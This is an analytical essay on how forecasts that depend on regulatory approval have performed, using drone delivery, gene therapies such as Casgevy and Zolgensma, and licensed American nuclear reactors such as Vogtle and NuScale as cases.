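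The same interview contained a clue about the lag. Amazon's grocery service, which needed no permission from the FAA, had taken five years to expand from Seattle to a second city, Los Angeles. Bezos explained that the company had been learning "how to make it make financial sense." A viewer could have used those five years as a starting point for estimating how fast Amazon would expand an expensive new kind of delivery.

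### A hundred thousand jobs

In March 2013, the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, published a more detailed forecast, *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States*. AUVSI predicted 103,776 new jobs by 2025 and $82.1 billion of economic impact between 2015 and 2025, once drones were integrated into US airspace. It called the lack of a regulatory structure the main obstacle, assumed integration would happen in 2015, and foresaw "few limitations to rapid growth" under sensible rules.

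The growth itself was an assumption. AUVSI had sales double after the first year, rise by 50% the next year and then grow by 5% a year. Its $13.66 billion for the first three years, divided in the ratio 1:2:3, puts the third year at $6.83 billion. Growth of 5% a year from there gives $10.09 billion in 2025 and a total of $82.1 billion, exactly as published. The jobs figure follows the same curve:

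70,240 jobs after three years × 1.05⁸ ≈ 103,776 jobs in 2025

AUVSI also warned that every year of delay would cost more than $10 billion, or $27.6 million a day. That matches the $10.09 billion for 2025, the year that would drop out of the period if everything started a year late. The model assumes that regulators can delay growth but that nothing can slow it once it starts. AUVSI said the question was how fast people would adopt drones, not whether they would, partly because drone sales in Japan had grown by more than 20% a year at first. It also recommended a follow-up study of how people adopt new technology.

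"Integration" in AUVSI's report can be read in two ways. If it means the August 2016 rule, the late start lowers the model's forecast for 2025 by only 5%, to about 98,800 jobs, so that delay could not explain a large shortfall. If it means routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, the condition had not been met by the end of 2025 and the forecast is untested.

In the forecast, farming and public safety made up about 90% of the market, and freight was one of several other uses listed. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to delivery, but the 2016 rule is a fairer test of it than of Bezos's, because a farmer checking crops for disease can often keep the drone in sight in daylight. Spraying pesticide does require further permission.

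Several of the other assumptions can be scored:

- Integration in 2015 was false on either reading.
- AUVSI presumed that no state had passed restrictive drone laws, and Idaho and Texas passed such laws within months.
- It expected 34,000 manufacturing jobs within three years, but DJI, a Chinese company, went on to supply most of the drones that Americans bought.

The total of 103,776 jobs is harder to score because it includes jobs, such as those of grocery clerks and teachers, created when drone workers spend their wages. Counting only drone companies' employees would therefore give too low a figure, and the forecast should stay unresolved until someone makes a comparable estimate for 2025. The headline of AUVSI's own summary on Robohub, *Commercial opportunities to create more than 100,000 manufacturing jobs* (2013), can already be marked wrong, because the report never forecast that many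 jobs in manufacturing.

### Deliveries so far

Three companies publish enough to compare their deliveries with their targets. Wing's figures come from a company release, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (sUAS News, 2026), and from *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026) gives the delivery total for Zipline, a Californian company that started by delivering blood in Rwanda. *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership* (Chen, 2026) gives its most ambitious target. Amazon's target of a million deliveries comes from an internal meeting in March 2026, reported in *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (Popa, 2026).

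| Company | Deliveries | Target | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | Well over 1 million in total by June 2026 | Service for 40 million people by 2027 | Just over 3 million customers in range in October 2026 |
| Zipline | 2.5 million in total by July 2026 | 1 million a day with Uber | The total equals two and a half days at the target rate |
| Amazon | Hundreds of thousands in 2026 by August | 1 million in 2026 | Needs about 2,740 a day on average over the year |

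Amazon reported "thousands of deliveries made daily" in August, so its target was achievable but not certain. If it had made 400,000 by 19 August, for example, it would have needed nearly 4,500 a day for the rest of the year. Wing's target counts people who could order, not deliveries.

These services grew without the general rule. Amazon was already in ten metropolitan areas by August 2026, so if the invented drone company in the first section had made the general rule its condition, it could have reached its ten cities before the condition was met. Koetsier (2026), in *Wing And Walmart Bring Drone Delivery To Memphis*, writes that full FAA approval "would really open the floodgates". He may be partly right, because each waiver takes time and covers only one company's operations. But companies would still need enough drones, and Wing plans to spend up to $125 million on a factory because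 it does not yet have enough. Zipline raised $1.5 billion in November 2026, and Walmart agreed to add 300 sites, but Zipline's chief executive said, "This is a different scale and it's going to be hard" (Dina (2026), in *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*).

### What still limits an approved service

Amazon's approval to fly from Darlington, its only British site, is narrow. Popa reports that Amazon may fly there only on weekdays, in daylight and in fair weather, within 7.5 miles of the site. It may make at most 10 flights an hour and 100 deliveries a day, and the permission expires on 31 December 2026. With about 260 weekdays in a year, the site could make at most about 26,000 deliveries a year, and bad weather would reduce that number. Amazon would need 38 or 39 such sites, all working at their limit, to make a million deliveries a year. A forecaster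 could therefore have been right that Amazon would deliver by drone in Britain once the regulator agreed, and still have been wrong to expect wide use.

On 29 July 2026 one of the Darlington drones came down in a garden, and Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch opened an inquiry. Amazon says the aircraft was working and touched an object in its path. The inquiry is open as the permission comes up for renewal, so a single accident could affect the whole British service.

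Other limits have little to do with the regulator. In November 2026 Wing's drones could carry about 2.75 pounds, though the company was aiming for five. Amazon limits drone packages to five pounds and the size of a large shoebox, which is enough for more than 60% of the items its customers buy most often, but not for a week's groceries.

Cost is the most important unknown. Amazon charges Prime members $2.99 for a drone delivery, or nothing if they spend at least $50, and charges everyone else $4.99. Those prices may be well below Amazon's costs if it is trying to attract customers. A van can drop off many parcels on one route, while a delivery drone typically flies back after each order, so the drone has to save a good deal on labor to compete. A forecast of wide use should therefore estimate the cost per delivery, which forecasters can't learn from a permit.

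Objections from neighbors can also limit drone deliveries. Amazon advertises its current drone as half as loud as earlier models, presumably because noise had been a problem. Residents of College Station, Texas, one of Amazon's first two American locations, complained about the noise, and the mayor objected in 2024 when the company sought permission for more flights. By August 2026 neither College Station nor the other original site, Lockeford in California, was on Amazon's list of locations, although the company still held its air-carrier certificate. Amazon may have left College Station for commercial reasons rather than because of the noise. The FAA controls the airspace, but local zoning can determine where a company puts its launch pads, and Wing says it works with local leaders before it starts in each new city.

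### Why use grew in Rwanda

Rwanda let Zipline start flying blood to hospitals in October 2016, two months after the American small-drone rule took effect. The drones flew far beyond anyone's sight from the beginning. Zipline did not get comparable freedom for commercial deliveries in the United States until 2023. Zipline is a Californian company, so its decision to launch in Africa is good evidence that American rules were holding it back.

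But Rwanda's government also wanted the service and paid for it, and Zipline had a modest number of fixed destinations, the hospitals. Blood is light enough for a small drone, spoils in storage and may be needed within the hour. Road journeys through Rwanda's hills are slow. A hospital that can order the right blood type when a patient needs it can keep less in stock and throw less away. Americans buying everyday items such as toothpaste have less need for drone delivery, because they usually have a car and a shop nearby.

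Permission and demand arrived together in Rwanda, so we can't tell how much each contributed to drone delivery's success there. Zipline's more recent growth in Africa has also involved public health. *Zipline inks Côte d'Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery* (Onukwue, 2026) reports that the company signed an eight-year deal in September 2026 to deliver health supplies for a third of the country's population. Before applying Rwanda's success elsewhere, a forecaster should look for a similar buyer as well as a willing regulator.

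### Turning "approved" into a precise condition

Before using a forecast that depends on approval, a reader should be able to answer four questions about it:

- **Which operation?** For a delivery drone, this means carrying goods for pay, out of the pilot's sight and without observers. The 2016 rule would have passed a vaguer test.
- **Where?** Permission for a suburb may not extend to a city center or the airspace near an airport.
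- **At what scale?** A limit of 100 deliveries a day rules out some outcomes however popular the service is.
- **Can the regulator revoke it, or let it expire?** If so, the forecast needs the permission to last until the deadline.

The invented company's condition might then read: "If, by the end of 2027, the FAA lets us carry parcels for pay beyond the pilot's sight, without observers, in ten named metropolitan areas and with at least 500 flights a day in each." The company should not add "and if we keep that permission", because if it lost its permit after a crash, it could then call its forecast untested, even though the forecast should have allowed for the risk of a crash.

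A precise condition is less likely to be met than a vague one, but meeting it is better evidence about the outcome. In the first section's example, approval of some kind had a probability of 0.6, and the probability of reaching ten cities given approval was 0.5. Suppose that only two-thirds of those approvals would permit the full service, and that reaching ten cities requires the full service. Approval for the full service then has a probability of 0.4, and the probability of reaching ten cities once it is granted is 0.75. The joint probability is still 0.3, but a reader who hears in 2027 that the drones are "approved" now knows to check whether the approval permits the full service before raising the estimate to 0.75.

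## Check who will pay for it and provide it: gene therapy

A drone permit may cover one suburb and a hundred deliveries a day, while a license from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually lets a company sell a medicine nationwide, to as many patients as fit the approved description. Medicines therefore show more clearly what happens after approval, because less of the remaining delay comes from waiting for further permission.

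Gene therapy treats disease by adding or changing genes in a patient's cells. Some products carry a working gene into the body inside a modified virus, called a vector. For others, a hospital removes some of the patient's cells, a laboratory alters them, and doctors put them back. Many gene therapies are one-time treatments that cost millions of dollars. The FDA regulates them alongside cell products that don't change genes, such as cord blood and lab-grown skin, so a forecast about "cell and gene therapies" covers both.

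### From approval to infusion

Casgevy, the first approved medicine to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, treats two inherited blood disorders. One of them, sickle cell disease, affects about 100,000 Americans and causes episodes of extreme pain. The FDA approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease in December 2023 and for the other disorder, beta thalassemia that requires regular transfusions, a month later. A patient then has to go through several steps:

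1. A doctor refers the patient to one of the hospitals that Vertex, the manufacturer, has authorized. The hospital checks that the patient is eligible, and an insurer or health service agrees to pay.
2. The hospital collects blood stem cells, sometimes in several sessions, and Vertex edits them.
3. The patient takes busulfan, a chemotherapy drug that clears the unedited stem cells out of the bone marrow.
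4. Doctors infuse the edited cells, keep the patient in hospital until the cells take hold, and follow up for years.

Vertex had to set up the hospitals first. It had activated 35 by August 2024, according to BioSpace's *Patients At Last Begin Receiving Vertex-CRISPR and Bluebird Sickle Cell Gene Therapies*. CRISPR Therapeutics, which developed Casgevy with Vertex, reported that 45 were active by mid-October and that about 40 patients had had cells collected. A year later, CRISPR Therapeutics reported that nearly 300 patients had been referred, about 165 had had a first cell collection and 39 had been infused.

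In 2025, 64 patients received Casgevy, 30 of them in the last quarter (BioSpace's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapies Casgevy and Lyfgenia Still Lacking Traction*). That leaves 34 for the first nine months, so only about five of the 39 could have received it in 2024, the first full year after approval.

Many of the other 261 referred patients had not dropped out and were still on their way to an infusion. Hospitals had infused about as many patients by autumn 2025 as they had collected cells from by autumn 2024. If nobody dropped out and hospitals treated patients in order, the wait from collection to infusion was a little under a year. If some did drop out, the others waited less.

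Most patients never start gene therapy. Victoria Gray, the first person with sickle cell disease to receive Casgevy, told a conference that doctors discourage patients who ask about it. She found the chemotherapy the hardest part of her treatment. The chemotherapy drug, busulfan, also carries a high risk of infertility, and children who have not reached puberty cannot bank sperm or eggs beforehand. Treatment also takes a long time, and patients healthy enough to qualify often have jobs they would have to leave. Courtney Rice, a consultant who followed the launch, told BioSpace that this "got glossed over in the parade" when the approvals came.

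A forecaster could have anticipated much of this in 2023. Patients with a matching sibling can have a bone-marrow transplant, which also requires harsh preparation and can cure the disease. About 15,000 Americans with sickle cell disease have such a sibling, but only 1,000 to 2,000 of them (7% to 13%) have the transplant. The same share of a hypothetical 20,000 patients eligible for Casgevy would be roughly 1,300 to 2,700 willing patients. The true figure could be higher, because Casgevy uses the patient's own cells and so avoids the risk that donor cells will attack the body. But this estimate would have been a better starting point than assuming that most eligible patients would want the treatment.

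### When payment is the obstacle

The price doesn't explain the slow start in the United States. An executive at the company that makes Lyfgenia, a rival sickle cell therapy approved on the same day, told BioSpace that the vast majority of patients remained untreated "despite broad reimbursement already in place". The executive has an interest in describing coverage as good, but the company would also have good reason to complain if insurers were refusing to pay.

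In Europe, payment took longer. Britain's regulator approved Casgevy in November 2023, but England's health service did not agree to fund it for sickle cell disease until January 2025. Vertex secured reimbursement in Germany only in May 2026 (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2026), more than two years after the European Union approved the therapy. By then Casgevy was approved in 39 countries, and a forecaster who counted them all as markets would have included some where almost nobody could get it.

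Other gene therapies have fared very differently after approval.

| Product and disease | Approval | Price at launch | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glybera, a rare disorder of fat metabolism | Europe, 2012 | About €1 million | One commercial patient; license lapsed in 2017 |
| Zynteglo, beta thalassemia | Europe, 2019 | About €1.6 million | Manufacturer left Europe in 2021; US approval in 2022 |
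| Zolgensma, spinal muscular atrophy | US, 2019 | $2.1 million | More than $1 billion in sales in 2021 |
| Hemgenix, hemophilia B | US, 2022 | $3.5 million | Still licensed in August 2026 |
| Roctavian, hemophilia A | US, 2023 | $2.9 million | Manufacturer decided in 2025 to look for a buyer |
| Casgevy, sickle cell disease and beta thalassemia | US, 2023–24 | $2.2 million | 64 patients infused in 2025 |
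| Lyfgenia, sickle cell disease | US, 2023 | $3.1 million | Over 100 patients treated by early 2026 |
| Beqvez, hemophilia B | US, 2024 | $3.5 million | Pfizer stopped selling it in 2025 |

Zynteglo is the clearest case of payment keeping an approved therapy from patients. European regulators had approved it and hospitals could have given it, but its manufacturer, bluebird bio, could not agree on a price with Germany and withdrew from Europe. When Pfizer stopped selling Beqvez, it instead cited weak interest from patients and doctors, who already had effective medicines for hemophilia B and a rival gene therapy. Beqvez was still on the FDA's *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* at the end of August 2026, so a researcher who used that list to measure adoption would count a drug that Pfizer no longer sells.

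Zolgensma shows that patients and insurers will accept a price of $2 million. It treats spinal muscular atrophy, a wasting disease that affects about one person in 10,000 and leaves the most severely affected infants never able to sit up. *Gene therapy for ultrarare diseases* calls it an even greater success than Luxturna, which restored sight to people with a form of inherited blindness. A child receives Zolgensma in a single infusion without chemotherapy, and parents have an urgent reason to accept it because the child can lose more movement with each month of delay. A 2019 forecast that approval would lead to wide use among affected infants in rich countries would have been broadly right.

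A company may not survive even if its drug reaches patients. Bluebird had three gene therapies on the American market, including Lyfgenia, and analysts expected Bluebird to start faster than Vertex because its treatment centers were already in place. By mid-August 2024, cells had been collected from only four Lyfgenia patients. Bluebird ran short of money and in February 2025 agreed to sell itself to two investment firms for $30 million, less than the list price of ten Lyfgenia treatments. The company, now called Genetix, has since treated more people with Lyfgenia than Vertex treated with Casgevy in 2025. Whether a forecast of Lyfgenia's success was right therefore depends on whether success means returns for Bluebird's shareholders or treatment for patients.

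### The FDA forecasts its own approvals

On 15 January 2019 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and its head of biologics, Peter Marks, predicted that by 2025 the agency would approve "10 to 20 cell and gene therapy products a year" (BioSpace's *FDA Develops Guidelines to Handle Expected Influx of Gene and Cell Therapy*). They were forecasting their own agency's decisions, and they based the forecast on the products then in development and how often such products succeed in trials. The agency expected that by 2020 it would receive more than 200 applications a year to start human trials, on top of more than 800 already on file, and it planned to hire 50 more reviewers.

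The FDA's own records allow a count.

| Period | Gene therapies approved | Other cell products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Encelto, Zevaskyn, Papzimeos, Itvisma, Waskyra | None | 5 |
| 2026, to 23 September | Kresladi, Otarmeni, Tudriqev, Genglycos, Fayuvi | Tregzi | 6 |

The forecast was wrong for 2025, when the total was five, half the bottom of the forecast range. FDA's *2025 Biological License Application Approvals* also includes a nerve graft, but it contains no living cells, and counting it would raise the total only to six. A stricter count would be four, because Itvisma is a version of Zolgensma for older patients. The 2026 total was six with 14 weeks left in the year, so reaching ten would have taken four more approvals in that time. FDA's *2026 Biological License Application Approvals* and FDA's *What's New for Biologics* give the dates of four of the six, and the other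 two joined the agency's list between late April and the end of August.

A careless summary can make the FDA's forecast of 10 to 20 new products a year by 2025 look much too low, when it was much too high. BioPharm International's *Cell and Gene Therapies Gain Streamlined FDA Oversight* left out the words "a year". Bloomberg Law's *Gene Therapy Drug Approval to Skyrocket by 2025, FDA Says* (2019) reported 16 approved products when the FDA made its forecast. The list had grown to 53 by the end of August 2026, including five added that year, so 32 were added from 2019 to 2025. That is well above a total of 10 to 20, but it averages fewer than five a year.

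The mix of products on the list also changed. Four of the 16 products approved by January 2019 delivered or altered genes. By August 2026, 32 of the 53 did, and nine of the rest were cord blood from different blood banks. The FDA was right that gene therapy would grow quickly from a small base.

The FDA overestimated its own approvals, despite having confidential access to every application, because it controls only the last step. Companies must first finish their trials, show that the treatment works and prove that they can make every batch to the same standard. Ultragenyx's Fayuvi, for example, stalled on manufacturing grounds a little over a year before the company won its first gene therapy approval, for Genglycos, in August 2026 (Kansteiner (2026), in *Ultragenyx, after FDA speed bump, lands 1st gene therapy nod*). The FDA approved Fayuvi that September. Companies also ran short of money,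 and therapies that entered trials around 2020 may have needed longer than five years. The FDA's figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

Some academics erred in the other direction. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* used a million simulations to estimate that the FDA would approve 18.3 gene therapies between January 2020 and January 2034, with a 90% interval of 14 to 23. By late September 2026, the FDA had already approved 28 products since January 2020 that deliver or alter genes. Excluding engineered immune cells for cancer, the number is 22, close to the top of the interval with more than seven years left. The simulation started from therapies already in late-stage trials, so some of the surplus may be newer products that it wasn't designed to count.

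### Forecasts of patients and sales

Approvals are easier to count than patients, and forecasts of patient numbers have to predict both. In *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France*, Lee, Seyedmousavi and colleagues (2024) first estimated how many products would launch by 2030, using the time each still needed and its probability of success. They then estimated how many people those products would treat, so an error in the number of launches carries into the number of patients.

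The American simulation assumes that the share of eligible patients who receive a therapy rises to a maximum over a set period, and it tests the effect of raising or lowering either the maximum or the time taken to reach it by 20%. That is better than assuming that every eligible patient gets treated, but the range is narrow. If the assumed maximum were 50%, the test would cover only 40% to 60%. It would miss an uptake of 10%, which is about the rate for transplants among sickle cell patients with a matching donor.

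FoCUS, an MIT project on paying for such medicines, predicted 40 to 60 important curative treatments by 2030. BioPharm International reports that the project expected these to reach about 50,000 patients and cost more than $200 billion a year. If the number of patients is also annual, the cost is at least $4 million per patient, close to the $3.95 million list price of Fayuvi reported in EconoTimes' *FDA Approves First Gene Therapy for Eligible Children With Sanfilippo Syndrome* (2026). The deadline is four years away. Approvals will be hard to count because someone has to decide which products are curative, but the number of patients is clearer. Fewer than 200 patients in total had received Casgevy or Lyfgenia by early 2026, so most of the 50,000 would have to come from other diseases, especially cancer.

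Sales forecasts have been too high for some treatments and too low for others. Kymriah, an engineered immune-cell treatment for blood cancer approved in 2017, sold less than expected, and the manufacturer of Provenge, a personalized treatment for prostate cancer, went bankrupt. *Delivering cellular and gene therapies to patients* cites both treatments to argue that "approval is not enough to help patients", because hospitals and insurers built their systems around pills and other mass-produced drugs.

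Casgevy's recent sales, however, have been higher than pessimists expected. Early in 2026, Tyler Van Buren, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, estimated that it could bring in $227 million that year, based on the number of patients who had begun cell collection, according to BioPharma Dive. Rice expected uptake to fall, because the patients who had been waiting for approval had probably already come forward. Rice seemed to be right for one quarter, when revenue dropped to about $43 million from roughly $54 million at the end of 2025 (30 infusions at that year's average of $1.8 million each). But it rose to $76 million in the second quarter and $99 million in the third, nearly six times the figure a year earlier (The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026)).

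The three quarters add up to about $218 million, so Casgevy needed only $9 million more to pass Van Buren's estimate. If the last quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about $317 million, 40% above the estimate. Van Buren had the right kind of evidence, since patients whose cells are in storage will probably be infused, but had warned that the timing was hard to predict. Vertex records revenue only when a patient receives the infusion, and BioSpace's *Vertex, CRISPR Set Lofty Goal for Casgevy Gene Therapy* reports that patients choose the date themselves and that some wait until after the holidays.

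At $1.8 million per infusion, third-quarter revenue corresponds to about 55 infusions, or a rate of 220 a year. That is still tiny next to the number of people with sickle cell disease, and some of the patients treated have beta thalassemia or live outside the United States. So a forecast of wide use by the end of 2025 would have failed, but wide use by 2035 remains plausible if growth continues.

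### Harms that appear after approval

Trials of gene therapies for rare diseases are often small, so some harms appear only after many people have been treated. If a therapy causes liver failure in one patient in 500, there is a 96% chance that a trial of 20 patients will include no cases (0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96), but an 86% chance of at least one case among 1,000 patients. As with Cruise's robotaxis, wider use can reveal harms that were not known when the regulator approved the product.

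Sarepta's Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which progressively weakens boys' muscles. The FDA approved it in 2023 for boys aged four and five who could walk, and a year later extended the approval to older patients, including those who could not walk. In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it. Sarepta paused shipments that summer at the FDA's request, then resumed them for patients who could walk. In November the FDA added its most serious type of warning and withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk. A forecast that treated the 2024 approval as lasting would have counted many patients who soon lost access.

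The deaths also affected products that the FDA had not yet approved. Sarepta used the same viral vector in its experimental treatments for another group of muscle diseases, and the FDA had given the vector a platform designation, which lets a company reuse evidence from one product in applications for others (Citeline's *FDA's NDA And BLA Approvals*). In July 2025 the FDA halted trials of those treatments and revoked the designation (news item in BioPharma Boardroom's *Avobis Bio Seeks FDA RMAT Designation for AVB-114*). Products that share technology can be approved faster, but a safety problem in one can stop all the others.

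Even a successful gene therapy can face new safety questions years after approval. In November 2026, more than seven years after Zolgensma was approved, Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumors in treated patients (McKenzie 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). The tumors may be related to the therapy, but nine reports are not enough to establish that it caused them. Researchers would need to compare the number of tumors with the number expected among thousands of similar untreated children.

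### What faster approval changes

The FDA has recently made several parts of the process easier. In January 2026 it announced more flexible requirements for cell and gene therapies (Observer-Reporter's *FDA increases flexibility on requirements for cell and gene therapies* (2026)). *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes the agency's October guidance, which offers a framework for approving therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. Different mutations can cause the same disease, and each may need a slightly different treatment. If a company had to run a full trial for every mutation, it would not develop a treatment for a mutation that affects only a dozen people.

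For such patients, approval may have been the main obstacle, or close to it, because the required evidence cost too much for anyone to develop a treatment. The new routes don't settle who will pay to manufacture a drug for a dozen people or which hospitals will learn to give it. Covid-19 vaccines reached people within days of authorization, but governments had already bought the doses and arranged to distribute them.

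The FDA can also become more or less flexible over time. In November 2025 uniQure, which is developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, said that the agency's feedback had undercut its plan to seek approval mainly on early trial data (CGTLive (2025)). The company later decided to file after all, which BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* attributes to major shifts at the FDA. An estimate of the probability of approval made in between would have depended as much on the agency's next change of policy as on the quality of the drug.

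Casgevy's latest approval was one of the fastest. On 1 July 2026, 53 days after Vertex applied, the FDA extended it to children as young as two, which made about 5,500 more patients potentially eligible. The review could hardly have been shorter, but these children still need cell collection and chemotherapy with busulfan, and parents must decide whether to risk a child's fertility before the child is old enough to have a say. CRISPR Therapeutics and other companies are working on treatments that would edit stem cells inside the body, without busulfan. If one of them works, it could increase uptake more than cutting another month from the FDA's review.

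## Check whether it can be financed and built: nuclear power

An American utility can get permission for a reactor before it starts building, whereas a drug company asks for FDA approval after it has made the drug and tested it on patients. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues *combined licenses*, which cover both building and running a reactor, and a utility can hold one for years without starting construction. Nearly all the spending comes after the license, so a forecast that begins "once the reactor has its license" has to allow for raising billions of dollars and for perhaps a decade of building.

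### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) forecast that the world would have 4,450 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Actual capacity in 2000 was less than 352 GW, so the forecast was more than 12 times the real figure. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a forecast of 1,200 GW in the United States by 2000, which it attributes to the government's Energy Information Administration. The country had 98 GW, so that forecast was too high by about the same factor.

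Forecasts over shorter periods also changed a great deal. The IAEA collected predictions of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980:

| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity expected in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

Between 1971 and 1974, forecasters cut their estimate of nuclear capacity in 1980 by a third, even though rising fossil fuel prices should have helped nuclear power. The cut was still too small, because the 102 GW they then expected for 1980 is more than the country had in 2000.

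Licensing was at most part of the reason these nuclear forecasts were too high. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) attributed the shortfall to slower growth in electricity use in industrial countries, which led utilities to cancel or delay new plants. A utility has little reason to finish even a licensed plant if its customers don't need the electricity. Like most of the 31 predictions about self-driving cars, these forecasts are better evidence of general overoptimism than of the effect of assuming approval.

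Forecasters later erred in the other direction. Nuclear Engineering International reports that US government projections of nuclear power in 2000 were consistently too low, even those published in 1999. After the Chernobyl accident, forecasters did not expect owners to extend the lives of their reactors and shorten maintenance shutdowns. Both changes raised output without new plants.

### Fourteen licenses, two working reactors

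In 2005 Congress tried to revive the nuclear industry with tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delays. Gas prices were rising, and companies expected limits on carbon emissions. By late 2008 they had announced plans for up to 30 new reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

The NRC eventually licensed 14 new reactors. The license dates below come from the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*, and the waits are calculated from application dates in other NRC lists.

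| Reactors | Wait for license | License issued | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | 3.9 years | February 2012 | In operation since July 2023 and April 2024 |
| Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | 4.0 years | March 2012 | Owners stopped building in 2017 |
| Fermi 3, Michigan | 6.6 years | May 2015 | Licensed, not started |
| South Texas 3 and 4, Texas | 8.4 years | February 2016 | Owner gave up the licenses in 2018 |
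| Levy 1 and 2, Florida | 8.2 years | October 2016 | Owner gave up the licenses in 2018 |
| Lee 1 and 2, South Carolina | 9.0 years | December 2016 | Licensed, not started |
| North Anna 3, Virginia | 9.5 years | June 2017 | Licensed, not started |
| Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida | 8.8 years | April 2018 | Licensed, not started |

The announced reactors were more likely to get a license than to produce electricity once licensed. Of the 30 announced, 14 (about 47%) got a license, and two of those 14 now produce electricity, a base rate of 14%.

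The 14% base rate applies to a forecast with no deadline. If reactors had to be running within ten years of getting their licenses, the rate would be zero. Vogtle's two reactors took more than 11 and 12 years from license to commercial operation, and none of the others will meet that deadline because nobody is building them.

The figure of two in 14 is also rough, because the 14 reactors belong to eight projects. Owners tended to build or abandon paired reactors together, and all eight projects faced the same gas prices. The evidence is closer to one success in eight, from one country in one period. Some utilities may also have wanted the license mainly as an option, because applying costs little compared with building a reactor and a license holder can wait to see whether building becomes worthwhile. A license sought for that reason is weak evidence that the utility intended to build.

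Most of the 30 projects stalled for economic reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, they went on hold because the price of natural gas fell after 2008 and companies could no longer count on limits on carbon emissions to make gas plants more expensive.

The Summer reactors got further. Construction was well under way, but late and far over budget, when Westinghouse, their designer, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. The owners abandoned the project that July.

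Vogtle is a useful comparison because its owners were building the same Westinghouse design, the AP1000, under licenses that the same regulator had issued seven weeks earlier. Vogtle also had severe delays and cost overruns. So neither the license nor the design explains why Vogtle's two reactors were completed and the other pair wasn't. Money may explain more of the difference. The Energy Department guaranteed $12 billion of loans for Vogtle, the last of them in 2019. In 2018 Congress extended a tax credit that Vogtle would otherwise have lost by starting up after 2020.

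Even a finished reactor with a valid license may not keep running. Owners closed 13 American reactors between 2013 and 2022, and all 13 had substantial time left on their licenses or could have sought an extension. Seven could not compete in their regional electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs, and three closed under agreements with their states.

### NuScale: approval after the cancellation

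NuScale, an American company, designed a reactor small enough to build in a factory. Its first customer was to be UAMPS, a group of mostly small municipal power companies based in Utah. They planned to install six 77-megawatt reactors (462 megawatts in total) in Idaho and have them running by 2029. The federal government offered the project up to $1.4 billion.

The estimates rose before anyone had built a reactor. NRECA's *NuScale and UAMPS End SMR Project* (2023) gives the construction costs, and Yurman gives the price of electricity.

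| | 2021 estimate | January 2023 estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $5.3 billion | $9.3 billion | 75% |
| Construction per kilowatt | About $11,500 | About $20,100 | 75% |
| Electricity per megawatt-hour | $58 | $89 | 53% |

Yurman attributes the increases to the cost of steel, concrete and major components. UAMPS' members could withdraw and recover most of their expenses if the price passed a set level. New subscriptions stalled, and the total never reached the 80% the project needed to go ahead. In November 2023 NuScale and UAMPS ended the project, saying it was unlikely to "have enough subscription to continue toward deployment" (World Nuclear News' *Idaho SMR project terminated*). The project had already used $232 million of the federal money, according to Bloomberg's *First US Small Nuke Project Canceled After Costs Climb 53%* (2023), though E&E News' *IG cites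 DOE oversight ‘failures’ on NuScale nuclear project* puts the government's loss at $183 million.

The NRC approved the 77-megawatt design on 29 May 2025, more than 18 months later. Anyone who had forecast that the Idaho plant would be built once the NRC approved its reactor would have been wrong, because by the time the approval came, the plant could no longer be built.

An earlier approval would have saved the plant only if it had kept the price down, because the price drove the members away. It might have done so, since the project began in 2015 and NuScale would have paid less for steel ordered several years earlier. But a company usually can't order parts for six reactors until it has customers for the electricity, and some of UAMPS' partners had already dropped out in 2020, when the cost was much lower.

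### Regulation after the license

Many supporters of nuclear power would say that regulators, not the market, caused the problems in these cases. They would argue that regulation adds to the cost of a plant throughout its design, construction and operation, so a licensed reactor still hasn't cleared the regulatory hurdle. The Trump administration argues that the NRC has been a roadblock to past projects (E&E News' *TerraPower’s Wyoming project secures NRC construction permit*).

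The licensing times in the table of 14 reactors support this view. Every company applied between 2007 and 2009. The four reactors that got licenses in about four years all went into construction, and none of the ten that waited between six and a half and nine and a half years did. By the time those ten were licensed, the high gas prices that had made them attractive had ended. If the regulator had been faster, more of them might have been under construction before the market changed.

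Cheap gas may itself have caused some of the long waits, since a utility that has lost interest in a project has little reason to answer the NRC's questions quickly or pay engineers to revise its application. An early start also did not guarantee success. Summer's owners got their licenses in four years and ended up with two unfinished reactors. If all 14 reactors had moved as fast and done as well as those at Vogtle and Summer, seven would now be running. That estimate is probably too high, because Vogtle and Summer may have been the strongest projects to begin with.

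Regulators can also change the rules after they grant a license. In March 2012, a month after Vogtle got its licenses, the NRC responded to the Fukushima disaster by ordering all American reactor operators to prepare for worse floods and earthquakes than their plants were designed for. It also required stronger vents on reactors similar to Fukushima's. The industry opposed a proposed requirement for filters on those vents as too expensive, and the NRC decided in 2015 not to pursue it. In 2019 the NRC dropped several other proposed requirements because most commissioners thought the benefits didn't justify the costs.

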